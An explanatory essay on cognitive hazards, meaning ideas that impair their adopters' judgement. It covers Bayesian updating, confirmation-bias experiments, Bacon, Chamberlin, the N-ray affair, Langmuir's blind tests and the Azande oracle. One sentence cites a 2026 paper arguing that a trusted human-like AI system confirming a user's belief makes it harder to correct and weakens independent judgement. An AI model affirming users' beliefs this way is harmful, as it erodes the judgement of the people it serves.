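# Cognitive hazards: ideas and models that can damage the judgement of those who adopt them

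## What makes an idea hazardous to the person who holds it

A cognitive hazard is an idea, theory or model, whether true or false, that is at least part of the reason its adopter becomes worse at finding out the truth or at choosing well. The adopter is the person who takes up the idea and reasons or acts with it. Philosophers and historians of science have worried about such ideas since the seventeenth century, and psychologists have since tried to observe their effects in experiments.

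In an invented example, a doctor reads a book that attributes nearly all long-lasting tiredness to mild inflammation of the gut. Persuaded, she starts putting her tired patients on a diet. For the first few months she still orders the usual blood tests for thyroid disease and anaemia. Then she orders fewer, because she thinks she already knows what is wrong, and within a year she has stopped. Some patients get better, as tired people often do regardless of treatment, and she credits the diet. Others move to another practice, where a doctor finds that one of them has an underactive thyroid, but she never hears about it.

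Suppose the same doctor also believes that a certain drug comes in 50-milligram tablets when it comes in 25. The pharmacist calls to correct her, and she drops the belief that day. The mistake about the tablets might well do more damage in the short run, but it doesn't impair her ability to correct it. She would need thyroid results to find out that she is wrong about the gut, and she no longer orders them because of her theory. Unlike an ordinary false belief, which gives way to contrary evidence, a cognitive hazard alters the process by which the adopter would correct it.

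This doctor has lost "error metabolism", the ability to act on a rough theory and use the resulting mistakes to improve it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen borrows the term from the philosopher of science William Wimsatt in *Hostile Epistemology*, a 2022 address. People need this ability because they have limited time and cannot wait for perfect theories. Evidence of error normally restarts an inquiry, but it cannot do so if the adopter never sees it, or if the belief comes with reasons to distrust anyone who might supply it.

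An idea is hazardous in the sense used here if it damages the judgement of the person who holds it, which is separate from the harm people can do to others with an idea. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon as an example of hazardous information, but someone could study that blueprint and put others in danger without reasoning any worse. The research group Convergence Analysis distinguishes such cases from knowledge that directly harms the knower, for which it finds no established term ("cognitohazard", from fiction and internet forums, is one candidate). That category is still too broad here because it includes film spoilers, which harm the person who learns them without impairing their judgement.

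### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it makes the doctor's trouble easier to locate. The prior is the probability she gives a claim before seeing some piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

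posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

In the months when the doctor still ordered tests, she might have given an 80% probability to the claim that a particular patient's tiredness came from the gut, then received a clearly abnormal thyroid result. If such a result occurs in 5% of patients whose tiredness comes from the gut and in 50% of those whose tiredness has another cause, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.1. Her odds would have fallen from 4:1 to 0.4:1, a probability of about 29%.

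If she does not order the test, she has no result to update on and stays at 80%. If she orders it but tells herself that laboratories make mistakes and treats the ratio as 0.5, she ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, and continues the diet. The gap grows with each round. A second, independent result of the same strength should bring her down to about 4%, but if she discounts it in the same way, she is still at 50%.

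A high prior is consistent with the rule. A doctor with good grounds for her 80% confidence should need strong evidence before she gives it up, but an observer may not be able to tell that confidence from stubbornness. Much of the dispute over whether commitment to a theory does harm stems from this difficulty.

### Four routes to harm

An idea can change what evidence its adopter looks for, as it did with the thyroid tests. This happens even when little is at stake. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two patches contained more dots, gave them four seconds to look at the patches again however they liked, and then let them choose again. Participants would have done best to look at both patches equally, but they looked longer at the one they had already picked, especially when they felt confident. The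 more lopsided their looking, the less often they changed their minds. In one condition of a follow-up experiment, the researchers controlled the viewing times, often showing one patch for three times as long as the other. Lopsided viewing was then no longer linked to sticking with the first answer, so the link apparently depends on people choosing for themselves where to look.

Online searches follow a similar but weaker pattern. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Most terms were neutral, but between 9% and 34%, depending on the topic, leaned one way, and the lean correlated with the person's existing belief (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In another group, only 8% said they had chosen their terms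 to confirm a belief, so people can search one-sidedly even when they sincerely want to know the answer.

The invented doctor has a fairly close counterpart in American hospital records. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients with congestive heart failure who came in short of breath. Such a patient's breathlessness may come from the heart, but it may also come from a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor arrived, a nurse wrote down the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of cases the note mentioned heart failure.

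| After adjustment for differences between patients | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Doctor ordered the blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Emergency department diagnosed a clot | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Patient had a clot diagnosis within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Clots were about equally common in both groups, but doctors who had read the words "heart failure" found fewer of them on the day. A line on a chart has a much narrower influence than a theory of disease, and Ly and colleagues think it probably contributes little to late diagnosis overall. They interpret the pattern as anchoring, or giving too much weight to the information that came first. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, an opinion paper prompted by a different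 experiment, suggest looking at which tests doctors order. Extra tests for the suspected disease and fewer for its rivals would point to confirmation bias, the one-sided search for and reading of evidence. By that standard, the hospital figures fit confirmation bias at least as well as anchoring. The distinction affects the remedy, since a pause or a different starting point may reduce anchoring, whereas confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for contrary evidence.

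An idea can also change how much weight its adopter gives to evidence they have perceived. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, showed 30 volunteers a series of twelve discs and asked them to estimate the central position around which the discs scattered. After the sixth disc, the volunteers had to commit to an answer of left or right. Discs that came soon afterwards and agreed with that answer moved the final estimate more than those that contradicted it. The researchers recorded the magnetic fields of the volunteers' brains and found that the visual areas registered the contradicting discs precisely, even though those discs had less influence on the estimate. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when a cue on the screen supplied the answer, which is closer to taking an idea from a book.

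An idea can also damage judgement by changing what its holder values. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes two friends on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they had not met their fitness trackers' daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera. A step count is a crude model of a healthy life, and for these friends it had replaced the aim it was supposed to serve. Nguyen argues that people in this position stop adjusting their values in light of their own experience. Following Bayes' rule does not prevent this, because the friends may have had every probability right and still chosen badly.

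The last way an idea can harm its holder is by changing the facts it describes. Bostrom gives the example of corruption, where honesty is an advantage if people expect honest dealing but a disadvantage if they expect bribery. Someone who comes to believe that everyone cheats therefore has a reason to cheat too, and if enough people reason the same way, the belief becomes accurate. Their evidence then supports the belief, and testing it against the world as it is would reveal no mistake. But that evidence does not show them that the world would have been different had they believed something else.

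True ideas can do harm by all four routes. The nurse's note was correct, since every patient in the study had heart failure, and a step counter may count accurately. News that officials take bribes can be accurate when it appears and still make bribery more common. Knowledge about human bias, Bostrom's example, can impair how a clever person weighs evidence by giving them a rebuttal to every objection, which leaves them less able to learn.

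### Three questions for the evidence

*Does the idea cause the harm, or do vulnerable people seek it out?* Suppose doctors who own the book about the gut turn out to be poor diagnosticians. The book may have made them so, or it may have appealed to doctors who already disliked ordering tests. The second possibility is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises from who joined them rather than from the effects of membership.

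The hospital study cannot fully rule one out. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe disease and fewer signs of a clot. Ly and colleagues adjusted for what the records contained and compared visits to the same doctor, but a nurse may have known things that were never recorded. Patients may also have told the doctor directly that it was their heart again.

In six of their studies, with 1,658 participants in all, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people one of two opposed phrases to search on Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase, by between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations. Because the phrases were assigned at random, prior leanings cannot explain the gap. The gap vanished when the researchers showed a further group identical, balanced results under different phrases, so the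 content of the results had changed people's opinions, not the wording of the phrase. This is strong evidence about opinions a few minutes after a search, but we can infer little from it about the effects of a doctrine someone has lived with for ten years, which no experimenter will assign at random.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who adopt such ideas are to blame. Quassim Cassam has written about Oliver, a man convinced that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job, and attributes his beliefs to his being "gullible, cynical, and prejudiced". Nguyen looks to Oliver's surroundings. Nobody can check every expert, so everyone relies on rough signs such as credentials, and everyone has to stop inquiring somewhere, often when a picture of the world starts to feel clear. A bogus institute can fake the credentials, and the inventor of a conspiracy theory can make it as clear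 as he likes because it doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen doesn't claim that this happened to Oliver, only that it is a possible alternative to a defect of character. The idea itself can still be at fault under this explanation, because Nguyen counts a neatly designed theory as part of a hostile environment.

*Does belief change action?* People believe many things that they never act on. In *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, a randomised trial, researchers in Cambridgeshire gave 569 healthy adults standard advice on diet and exercise, and also told two thirds of them their estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. Eight weeks later, the people who had learned their genetic risk were not significantly more active than those given only advice. The difference was 0.85 kilojoules per kilogram a day (95% confidence interval −2.07 to 3.77), and the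 trial was designed to detect a difference of 4.1. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, a review, pools six studies with 1,704 participants and also finds no effect on physical activity, though five of the six relied on self-reported exercise.

These results are a reason not to infer what people do from what they believe. But they concern a single fact, and acting on it takes effort. Following the doctor's theory took her less effort than her old routine did. People may well act more readily on an idea that allows them to stop doing something tedious. The drop in clot tests fits that guess but doesn't prove it.

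Park and colleagues see some room for adopters, or the communities around them, to recover, because a brain that has registered the contrary evidence could in principle still use it. Good intentions may not be enough, though. When Leung and Urminsky prompted people to allow for the narrowness of their own searches, it helped only a little. People revised their beliefs more when the search engine was altered to return broader results, which suggests that many participants had not come across the other side's evidence, rather than resisting it.

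A community can sometimes correct errors that its members miss. In the hospital data, the two groups had nearly the same rate of diagnosis after 30 days, so the clots were found, but late (the researchers could not tell whether the delay injured anyone). The invented doctor gets no such correction, because the practice that finds the thyroid disease does not write to her. Timing also makes the harm hard to measure. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of human-like AI systems, argues that a belief becomes harder to correct once a trusted system has confirmed it, and that the damage appears later, as weaker independent judgement and less willingness to consult other sources. If that is right, a study that ends with the conversation will miss most of the harm.

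## Scientists misled by a favourite theory, 1620 to 1953

Historians can follow a theory for decades, from its announcement until its last supporter gives up, and check what its supporters did when the evidence turned against them. Scientists and philosophers also worried about attachment to theories, and proposed remedies, long before psychologists tested people for it.

### Bacon's idols

In *The New Organon* (*Novum Organum*, 1620), the English statesman Francis Bacon argued that philosophers who present the laws of nature as already known stop other people from inquiring, and that this harm outweighs any good in their own work. The book offers a method to replace Aristotle's logic. Before explaining it, Bacon lists the false notions, or "idols", that his readers must guard against.

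Bacon sorted the idols by source. Idols of the Tribe come from human nature. People expect more order than they find, for example, and Bacon thought this was why astronomers had the planets moving in perfect circles. Idols of the Cave come from a person's own temperament, education and reading, so that someone who has spent years on one subject sees everything else in its terms. Idols of the Market Place come from words. Some words name things that do not exist, such as the "element of fire", and others are too loose to reason with. Bacon complained that "humid" could describe flame in one sense and glass in another.

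Idols of the Theatre come from philosophical systems and from bad rules of proof. Bacon compared every accepted system to a play, because its author has invented a world. He thought these systems, like invented stories, were neater and more pleasing than the truth. A student learns Aristotle's physics openly from a teacher and accepts it, rather than being born with it or absorbing it unawares while learning to talk. This makes the Idols of the Theatre the nearest of Bacon's categories to a cognitive hazard.

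He thought such systems rested on too few observations. Philosophers of Aristotle's kind took some everyday experiences without checking them and relied on argument for the rest. Aristotle wrote about experiments too, but Bacon believed that Aristotle had reached his conclusions first and then made experience fit them, leading it about "like a captive in a procession". Alchemists worked carefully on a few experiments and then twisted every other fact to fit. Their philosophy seemed almost certain to them and incredible to everyone else. Bacon also harshly criticised people who mixed philosophy with religion, including some moderns who tried to base physics on the first chapter of Genesis.

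Bacon thought it was useless to argue against a system, since he and its defenders agreed neither on premises nor on what counts as proof. Instead, he asked readers to put their notions aside for a while and get used to looking at particular facts.

Bacon thought everyone tends to cling to an opinion once they have adopted it, so he placed this tendency among the Idols of the Tribe. People draw everything else in to support the opinion. Even when the cases against it are stronger and more numerous, they overlook them, dismiss them as negligible, or find some distinction that lets them set the cases aside. He told of a man in a temple whose companions showed him a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and then escaped a shipwreck. When they asked whether he now admitted the gods' power, he asked where he could see the pictures of those who had made vows and drowned. People who drowned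 could not hang pictures, so the temple wall would look much the same whether or not vows work, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Bacon's best-known advice, which concerns the Idols of the Cave, is that students of nature should be suspicious of whatever the mind "seizes and dwells upon with peculiar satisfaction", and take extra care over it. He rightly did not tell them to reject it, because true ideas are satisfying too. One of his targets was William Gilbert, who had argued in 1600 that the Earth is a magnet. Gilbert was right about that but wrong about much of what he built on it, and Bacon's rule would have treated both as equally suspect.

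The rule also depends on people noticing their own satisfaction, and Bacon wrote that feelings colour the understanding, sometimes imperceptibly. He had more faith in tools. A compass lets almost anyone draw a perfect circle, even without a steady hand, and he hoped that his method, which moved in small steps from particular observations to general laws, would help the mind in the same way.

### Chamberlin's ruling theory

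Some nineteenth-century reformers wanted scientists to stop theorising and simply collect facts. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin thought this approach had failed, because study loses its vitality when nobody is looking for causes. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890, revised for geologists in 1897), he tried to work out how a theory that at first helps scientists comes to control their thinking.

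A favourite theory starts with a premature explanation. Suppose a geologist decides, after a quick look at one lake basin, that a glacier scoured it out. For consistency he explains the next basin in the same way, and soon he has a general theory based on little more than that first look. For a while he holds it tentatively. Chamberlin distrusted this stage because it lets researchers feel that they are being careful. A firm conclusion is justified only once they have examined the matter from every side, however long they have put it off.

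Meanwhile the geologist is growing fond of his theory. Chamberlin compared this to a parent's love for a child, and thought it began as soon as someone had an original explanation that seemed to work. Without meaning to, the geologist picks out and magnifies the facts that agree with the theory and neglects the ones that don't. He looks for more facts that agree, and bends both the theory and the facts a little to make them fit each other. Since most of what he now knows comes from this one-sided search, the theory seems to him overwhelmingly established. By then it is what Chamberlin called a ruling theory, one that directs what he investigates, what he observes and how he interprets his observations.

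Chamberlin allowed that a ruling theory might be true, and that a false one might provoke other people into useful work. Some later philosophers thought that science gains a good deal from scientists' stubbornness in defending their theories. Chamberlin was describing what he took to be common experience and gave no case histories. The experiment with patches of dots by Kaanders and colleagues supports his claim that people search selectively for evidence, but it raises doubt about whether affection for a theory is needed. People don't become attached to patches of dots, so having committed to an answer may be enough to make their search selective.

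The usual advice in Chamberlin's day was to treat a theory as a working hypothesis, a means of finding facts. He thought this was an improvement but a fragile one, since people can grow just as fond of a hypothesis. He proposed developing every reasonable explanation at the same time. The researcher then becomes the parent of a family of hypotheses and is less likely to favour one of them.

His example was the origin of the Great Lakes. He thought it practically certain that the basins had been river valleys before the ice came, that lobes of ice had then deepened them, and that the Earth's crust beneath them had bent downwards. Each explanation had supporters with good evidence, but none was adequate alone. Geologists still had to work out how much each process had contributed, and perhaps whether others had played a part. A geologist who had only the glacier theory would probably never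 get that far, because people who have found one real cause tend to stop looking for others.

The likelihood ratio is another reason to keep rival theories in mind. It compares the probability of the evidence if a claim is true with its probability if the claim is false, and nobody can estimate the second without some idea of what else might be true. A geologist who thinks only of glaciers will take every trace of ice in a lake basin as support for the theory that ice dug the whole basin. One who also considers rivers and a sinking crust will expect the same traces even if ice accounts for only a third of the basin, and will see that they are little help in estimating its share.

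Chamberlin acknowledged that considering several hypotheses at once has drawbacks. People who think along several lines at once can put only one of them into words at a time, and he suspected that this made them taciturn. Students would rather learn that glaciers scooped out the lakes than estimate how much each of three causes contributed. In practical affairs, someone who responds to every small piece of evidence may become indecisive, and sticking to a poorer plan can turn out better than switching between good ones. Beyond the drawbacks he listed, a scientist with several hypotheses may still favour one, and the right explanation may not be among them.

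In 1964 the physicist John Platt revived the idea as "strong inference", in which researchers write down rival hypotheses and then run experiments that can rule some of them out. The journal *Science* soon reprinted Chamberlin's essay, after readers had trouble finding copies. In *Revisiting Chamberlin*, Elliott and Brook (2007) recommend the original essay to ecologists, who now often compare several statistical models. They think scientists have frequently forgotten or misrepresented the essay's main message.

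### The N-ray affair

René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in eastern France, began by asking, reasonably, whether X-rays, discovered less than ten years earlier, were polarised. The effect of polarised rays varies with direction around their line of travel. *"N" Rays* (Blondlot, 1905), a collection of his papers, describes how he tested this in February 1903. He put a very small, faint electric spark in the path of the rays and turned it in different directions. The spark seemed brighter in one position, and a sheet of lead or glass in front of it seemed to dim it again.

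In March Blondlot placed a quartz prism in the beam, and a spark off to one side grew brighter, as though the prism had bent the rays towards it. But physicists had tried and failed to bend X-rays with a prism. Blondlot could have concluded either that his spark was a poor detector or that the radiation was not X-rays. He announced a new kind of light, which he later named after the city of Nancy. His March paper did not discuss the spark as a possible source of error, though Chamberlin's method would have required him to keep considering that explanation.

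By May he had found the rays in the light of an Auer burner, a gas lamp with a glowing mantle. He shut the lamp inside an iron lantern with an aluminium window, put a quartz lens outside, and moved the spark until it looked brightest, about 13.9 centimetres behind the lens. From such distances he calculated a refractive index, a measure of how strongly quartz bends the rays, of 2.93. A second lens gave 2.942. He also reported three other kinds of ray, with indices of 2.62, 2.436 and 2.29. The rays went through wood, tinfoil and gold leaf, but water stopped them, so a cigarette paper blocked them only when wet.

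Blondlot found each focus by judging the brightness of a spark by eye, and once he had the first index he could have worked out roughly where the second lens ought to focus. The agreement between the two lenses, to within half a per cent, is therefore less impressive than it looks. In other experiments the observer sat in a dark room and judged, again by eye, whether a faintly glowing screen or a patch of phosphorescent paint had brightened.

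Other researchers soon reported N-rays too. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, Augustin Charpentier, a professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported that living and dead bodies gave off the rays, and that shining them on the eyes helped people to see in the dark. Hines (1996), in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 confirming papers within a year of the announcement. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) puts the total at 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. The stranger results it lists include reports that strained steel gave off N-rays and that chloroform could suppress them. Researchers also reported N-rays from nerves, so some people hoped to photograph thoughts.

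Many physicists in Britain and Germany saw nothing. Some French scientists accused them of prejudice, and others suggested that only the more sensitive brains of the Latin races could detect the rays. National pride probably kept the dispute going, but it cannot have been the only cause, because scientists outside France also reported confirmations, and some French scientists also came to doubt the rays.

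In September 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood went to the laboratory to see for himself, and spent at least three hours there. According to The Skeptic, physicists at a meeting of the British Association had agreed that one of them should go, but Hines says the journal *Nature* sent him. Wood's letter to *Nature*, *The n-Rays* (1904), mentions neither and does not name the laboratory, though everyone in the field knew which one he meant.

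Wood's hosts first showed him a spark that was supposed to dim when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. He saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He proposed that they watch the screen and call out when he moved his hand into the beam. They never got it right. When he held his hand still in the path of the rays, they called the screen alternately bright and dark.

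They also had photographs in which the spark came out brighter with the rays than without. Wood estimated that the spark varied by about 25% on its own. The experimenter built up each pair of images from five-second exposures, sliding the plate by hand between the two sides, and knew which side was which. He could have produced the difference by unknowingly exposing one side for a fraction of a second longer each time.

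The next demonstration used an aluminium prism, which was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin line of phosphorescent paint across the spectrum and noted where the line brightened, claiming to detect movements of less than a tenth of a millimetre. The beam came through a slit about 3 millimetres wide. Wood said he was surprised that such a wide beam could show such fine detail, and his hosts told him that this was one of the astounding properties of the rays. He then found that removing the prism in the dark made no apparent difference to where they saw the bright places.

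Wood also asked them to tell from the screen whether he had set the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. They tried three times, were wrong each time, and blamed fatigue. People who could see the rays and were right nine times out of ten would fail all three trials only once in a thousand attempts, whereas people who were guessing would do so once in eight. The likelihood ratio is 0.001 / 0.125, or 0.008, so the result should have cut the odds that they could see N-rays to less than a hundredth of what they had been. But if tired observers can only guess, they will fail just as often when the rays are real, so the ratio rises to 1 and the trials provide no evidence either way. Observers do get tired, but these observers mentioned fatigue only after they had failed, and shortly after they had been placing lines to a tenth of a millimetre.

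The last experiment used a large steel file, which was supposed to sharpen the sight of anyone who held it near their eyes. One of the experimenters could see the hands of a dimly lit clock only when the file was there. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the man saw the hands just as well.

Later writers embellished the story of the prism. In the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, Wood removes it and then asks Blondlot to repeat his measurements, which come out the same. Tes' *Historic Blunders* adds that Wood afterwards put it back, that an assistant thought he was taking it out, and that the rays promptly disappeared. Neither scene is in the letter Wood signed in Brussels on 22 September, though the letter is damaging even without them.

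Belief faded quickly in most places. In the following years the French Academy of Sciences received only one more paper confirming the rays, according to the historian Mary Jo Nye, whom Hines quotes. The journal *Revue Scientifique* proposed a test in which Blondlot would identify which of several identical-looking sealed boxes held tempered steel and which held lead. The Spectator reports that he refused because the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial", and left everyone to form their own opinion. By 1907 the psychologist Henri Piéron was explaining the affair to French readers as auto-suggestion. Blondlot retired in 1909 and kept looking for the rays. The Skeptic's Dictionary rejects the story that his exposure drove him to madness and suicide.

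Wood's tests are better evidence than most history can offer, because they compare the same people with and without a piece of knowledge. One man's eyesight improved when he believed there was a file in front of him, and the belief caused the improvement. Gullible physicists may have been more likely to take up N-rays, but that would not explain the change. It is less clear that love for a theory played any part, because simple expectation can have this effect on anybody. The Spectator repeats a story about a lecturer demonstrating the newly invented telephone, who clearly heard a trumpet down the line although the trumpeter had mistaken the day and stayed at home. The parental affection for a theory that Chamberlin described is easier to see in Blondlot's later behaviour. He refused the test with the boxes and kept on for years after most others had stopped.

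### Langmuir's symptoms

Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at the American company General Electric, gave a talk in December 1953 on what he called "the science of things that aren't so". *Pathological Science*, a transcript of the talk that the company issued in 1968, discusses N-rays and several later cases and lists six symptoms that he thought they shared. Langmuir said that most of the people involved were honest.

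Each symptom also has a counterpart in respectable science:

| Langmuir's symptom | N-rays | Sound work |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the effect hardly depends on the strength of the cause | Ten bricks that had stored up rays did no more than one, by Langmuir's account | Brighter light of the same colour does not give more energy to each electron it knocks out of a metal |
| The effect is barely detectable, or needs a great many measurements | A slight brightening of a faint spark | The bending of starlight near the Sun, an early test of relativity |
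| Claims of great accuracy | Positions to a tenth of a millimetre from a slit some 3 millimetres wide | The wavelengths of X-rays, which physicists measured precisely within a few years |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Steel that responds to chloroform | Louis Pasteur's germs, which many people thought foolish |
| Excuses made up on the spot | Tired observers, insensitive eyes | Apparatus does break, and a scientist who blames it may be right |
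| Supporters rise to about half, then dwindle to nothing | About half the papers at one time confirmed the rays | Sound theories also divide opinion for a while, and only the ending differs |

A member of the audience made much the same objection, pointing out that the criteria would fit the evidence for relativity very well. Langmuir replied that the resemblance was superficial and that he did not rely on any single symptom. The early evidence that X-rays are waves had also looked doubtful, but within three or four years physicists were making precise measurements with them. When Pasteur tested his ideas about anthrax on sheep, he was right 25 times out of 25. In the pathological cases the effect never became clearer, however long people worked on it.

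That is a sensible test, but it takes years, and Langmuir accepted that nobody can apply it while a subject is still growing. His list is also weak because he drew it up from cases he already thought were mistaken and did not count how often successful discoveries had shown the same symptoms early on. Without that figure, a scientist who recognises four of the six symptoms in a colleague's work cannot calculate a likelihood ratio or judge how worried to be. The most useful warning sign is probably a claim of greater accuracy than the apparatus could deliver. Wood could spot that in an afternoon by comparing the width of the slit with the claimed precision.

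### Blind measurement

Langmuir had carried out a test like Wood's himself. In 1929 Bergen Davis, a physicist at Columbia University, reported that fast-moving alpha particles captured electrons, but only when the electrons travelled at certain exact speeds. His colleague Barnes sat in the dark counting flashes on a screen while an assistant, Hull, set the voltage that controlled the electrons' speed. A change of a hundredth of a volt was supposed to make the effect vanish. While Langmuir watched, Barnes counted 52 flashes at 325.01 volts and 48 at 325.02. He then tried a setting halfway between, counted 107, and took the high count for one of his peaks.

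Langmuir whispered to Hull to move the voltage by a tenth of a volt, far enough to lose the peak. Barnes, who did not know about the change, counted 96. Langmuir then wrote out a sequence for Hull to turn the voltage on and off, and to his surprise the counts followed it. Then he realised that Hull was sitting back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, because he had nothing to adjust, and that Barnes could see him. He told Hull to switch to a wrong voltage instead of zero and to fuss over the dial as before. About half of the next twelve readings were right.

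Barnes said at once that there was gas in the tube, and that a change of temperature must have bent the plates. Langmuir had no doubt that Barnes was sincere. Davis could not believe it and presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences that week. In 1931, though, the two men reported that they could not reproduce the effect and that suggestion might have influenced the counts, a concession Blondlot never made.

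A simple model shows why Barnes's honesty could not help him:

average count = background + *e* (if the effect is present) + *b* (if the observer expects it)

Here *e* is the real effect and *b* is what expectation adds. When Barnes knew the setting, he expected the effect exactly when it was supposed to be there, so the gap between his two kinds of reading was *e* + *b*. That gap was nearly 60 flashes, and he could not tell from the readings how much of it was real. Once Hull had disguised the setting, Barnes's expectations were as likely to be wrong as right. They still affected his counts, but on average they did so equally in both conditions, which left a gap of *e*. This gap was about zero, so expectation had produced nearly all of the earlier one.

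An honest observer's reports still include the bias *b*, because it affects what he sees. To correct for it he would need to know its size, but he has never taken a reading without expecting something, so he has no unbiased reading for comparison. Trying to be fair doesn't tell him the size, and neither would keeping several hypotheses in mind, as long as he knows how the switch is set. Blinding works even if nobody estimates the bias, admits to it or believes in it, much as Bacon's compass draws a good circle even in an unsteady hand.

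Blinding needs care. When Wood proposed a test of the N-ray photographs, he wanted one person to change the screens and another, who did not know which was in place, to expose the plates. He also wanted the same screen left in for two or three exposures running, so that nobody could guess the order by assuming that the screens alternated. Barnes's glimpse of Hull's chair shows how little information can spoil the result. Blinding also requires something that a second person can switch without the observer knowing. Nobody can do that with the origin of the Great Lakes or with Aristotle's physics, so Chamberlin's method is more useful for theories like those.

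Bias can return after the measurement, when someone decides which results to keep. J. B. Rhine of Duke University asked people to guess the order of 25 cards, where luck alone gives about 5 right, and reported averages of about 7. In one series he sealed the cards in envelopes so the guessers could not see them. Rhine told Langmuir that these people had scored low on purpose because they disliked him, and that it would be dishonest to include them in his average. Langmuir was recalling a talk from nearly twenty years earlier, so the details may be off. If his account is roughly right, Rhine knew the scores when he chose which ones to count.

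One of Langmuir's cases passed a blind test. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, claimed to identify chemicals in extremely weak solutions from tiny delays in the way light responded to a magnetic field, and he used the method to announce several new elements. He too judged faint changes of brightness by eye. In December 1930 a chemist gave him twelve unidentified samples, and Allison identified all of them in three hours, which luck cannot explain. Yet another chemist, Wendell Latimer, used the method to detect a heavy form of hydrogen, published the result, and could never get it to work again. The American Chemical Society eventually stopped accepting papers on the effect, but in 1968 Allison, by then retired, was still working on it with students in the summers. Langmuir could not explain how Allison had passed the blind test. Some clue may have reached him, as one reached Barnes, but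 nobody identified it. Independent laboratories have to repeat even a blind result before it is strong evidence.

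## Belief systems that explain every result, 1937 to 2026

A self-sealing belief system is a set of beliefs whose adopters can explain away any evidence or argument against them, or even count it as support. Adopters learn the excuses along with the beliefs, unlike the physicists whom Robert Wood tested on N-rays, who had to think up an excuse when they failed.

### The poison oracle

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a famous example in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), after living among the Azande in what is now South Sudan. When they wanted to know who had bewitched a sick relative, they asked a poison called benge, made from a creeper. Someone told the poison to kill a fowl if a certain neighbour was the witch and to spare it if he was not, then fed the poison to the bird. As a check, they gave the poison to a second fowl with the instructions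 reversed. If both birds died, the answers contradicted each other.

A European would probably conclude that the fowls' deaths had nothing to do with the question. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations that Azande preferred. Someone might have gathered the wrong variety of creeper or broken a taboo. The owners of the forest where the creeper grew might have been angry and spoiled the poison. Witchcraft might have interfered, or the poison might have been old. Each of these is an auxiliary hypothesis, a side assumption that connects a theory to an observation and can be blamed when a prediction fails. Scientists rely on such assumptions too. A chemist whose reaction fails will suspect a dirty flask long before she doubts the established theory.

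Azande readily accepted that a particular witch-doctor was a fraud, but not that witch-doctors in general had no power. Evans-Pritchard also asked what would happen if someone gave benge to a fowl without first addressing the poison in the proper words. People didn't know and didn't care, since nobody would be foolish enough to waste good poison finding out. If a European tried it and the fowl died, they would say that the benge was bad, and that the death proved it. Evans-Pritchard thought they reasoned excellently within their beliefs but had no other terms in which to reason.

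It is less obvious that the oracle made their decisions worse. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison himself, ran his household by its verdicts, and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew. An answer that everyone accepts may be good enough for a minor choice even if it is random, but not for a person accused of murder by witchcraft. Azande grew up with the oracle rather than choosing it, which avoids a selection effect but also meant that Evans-Pritchard had no group of Azande without the oracle to compare them with.

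### Polanyi's three sources of stability

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed the Azande in *The Stability of Beliefs* (1952). He gave three reasons why people keep a framework of beliefs that their experience seems to contradict.

Polanyi called one of them circularity. People meet objections one at a time and answer each with other beliefs that nobody is questioning at the time. Azande who doubted an oracle's verdict could blame witchcraft, and if they doubted witchcraft, they could point to the times the oracle had detected it. Polanyi compared this to a dictionary, which defines every word using other words.

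A group can produce its own evidence for a shared belief. In an explorer's story that Polanyi retells, two African men went looking for honey. One found four full trees and the other only one. When the lucky man went back for his honey, a lion killed him, and a soothsayer announced that his envious companion had turned himself into the lion. The companion denied it, but he too believed that nobody dies by accident, and he had always trusted the ordeal by poison. When it went against him, he confessed. Polanyi thought that innocent communists confessed to sabotage in Soviet trials for a similar reason, because they shared their accusers' belief that somebody must be to blame when a boiler explodes. But the honey hunter's accusers tortured him, and Soviet interrogators put heavy pressure on their prisoners, so the confessions are poor evidence of what the accused believed. The stories are more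 informative about the accusers, who took each confession as further proof that they had been right.

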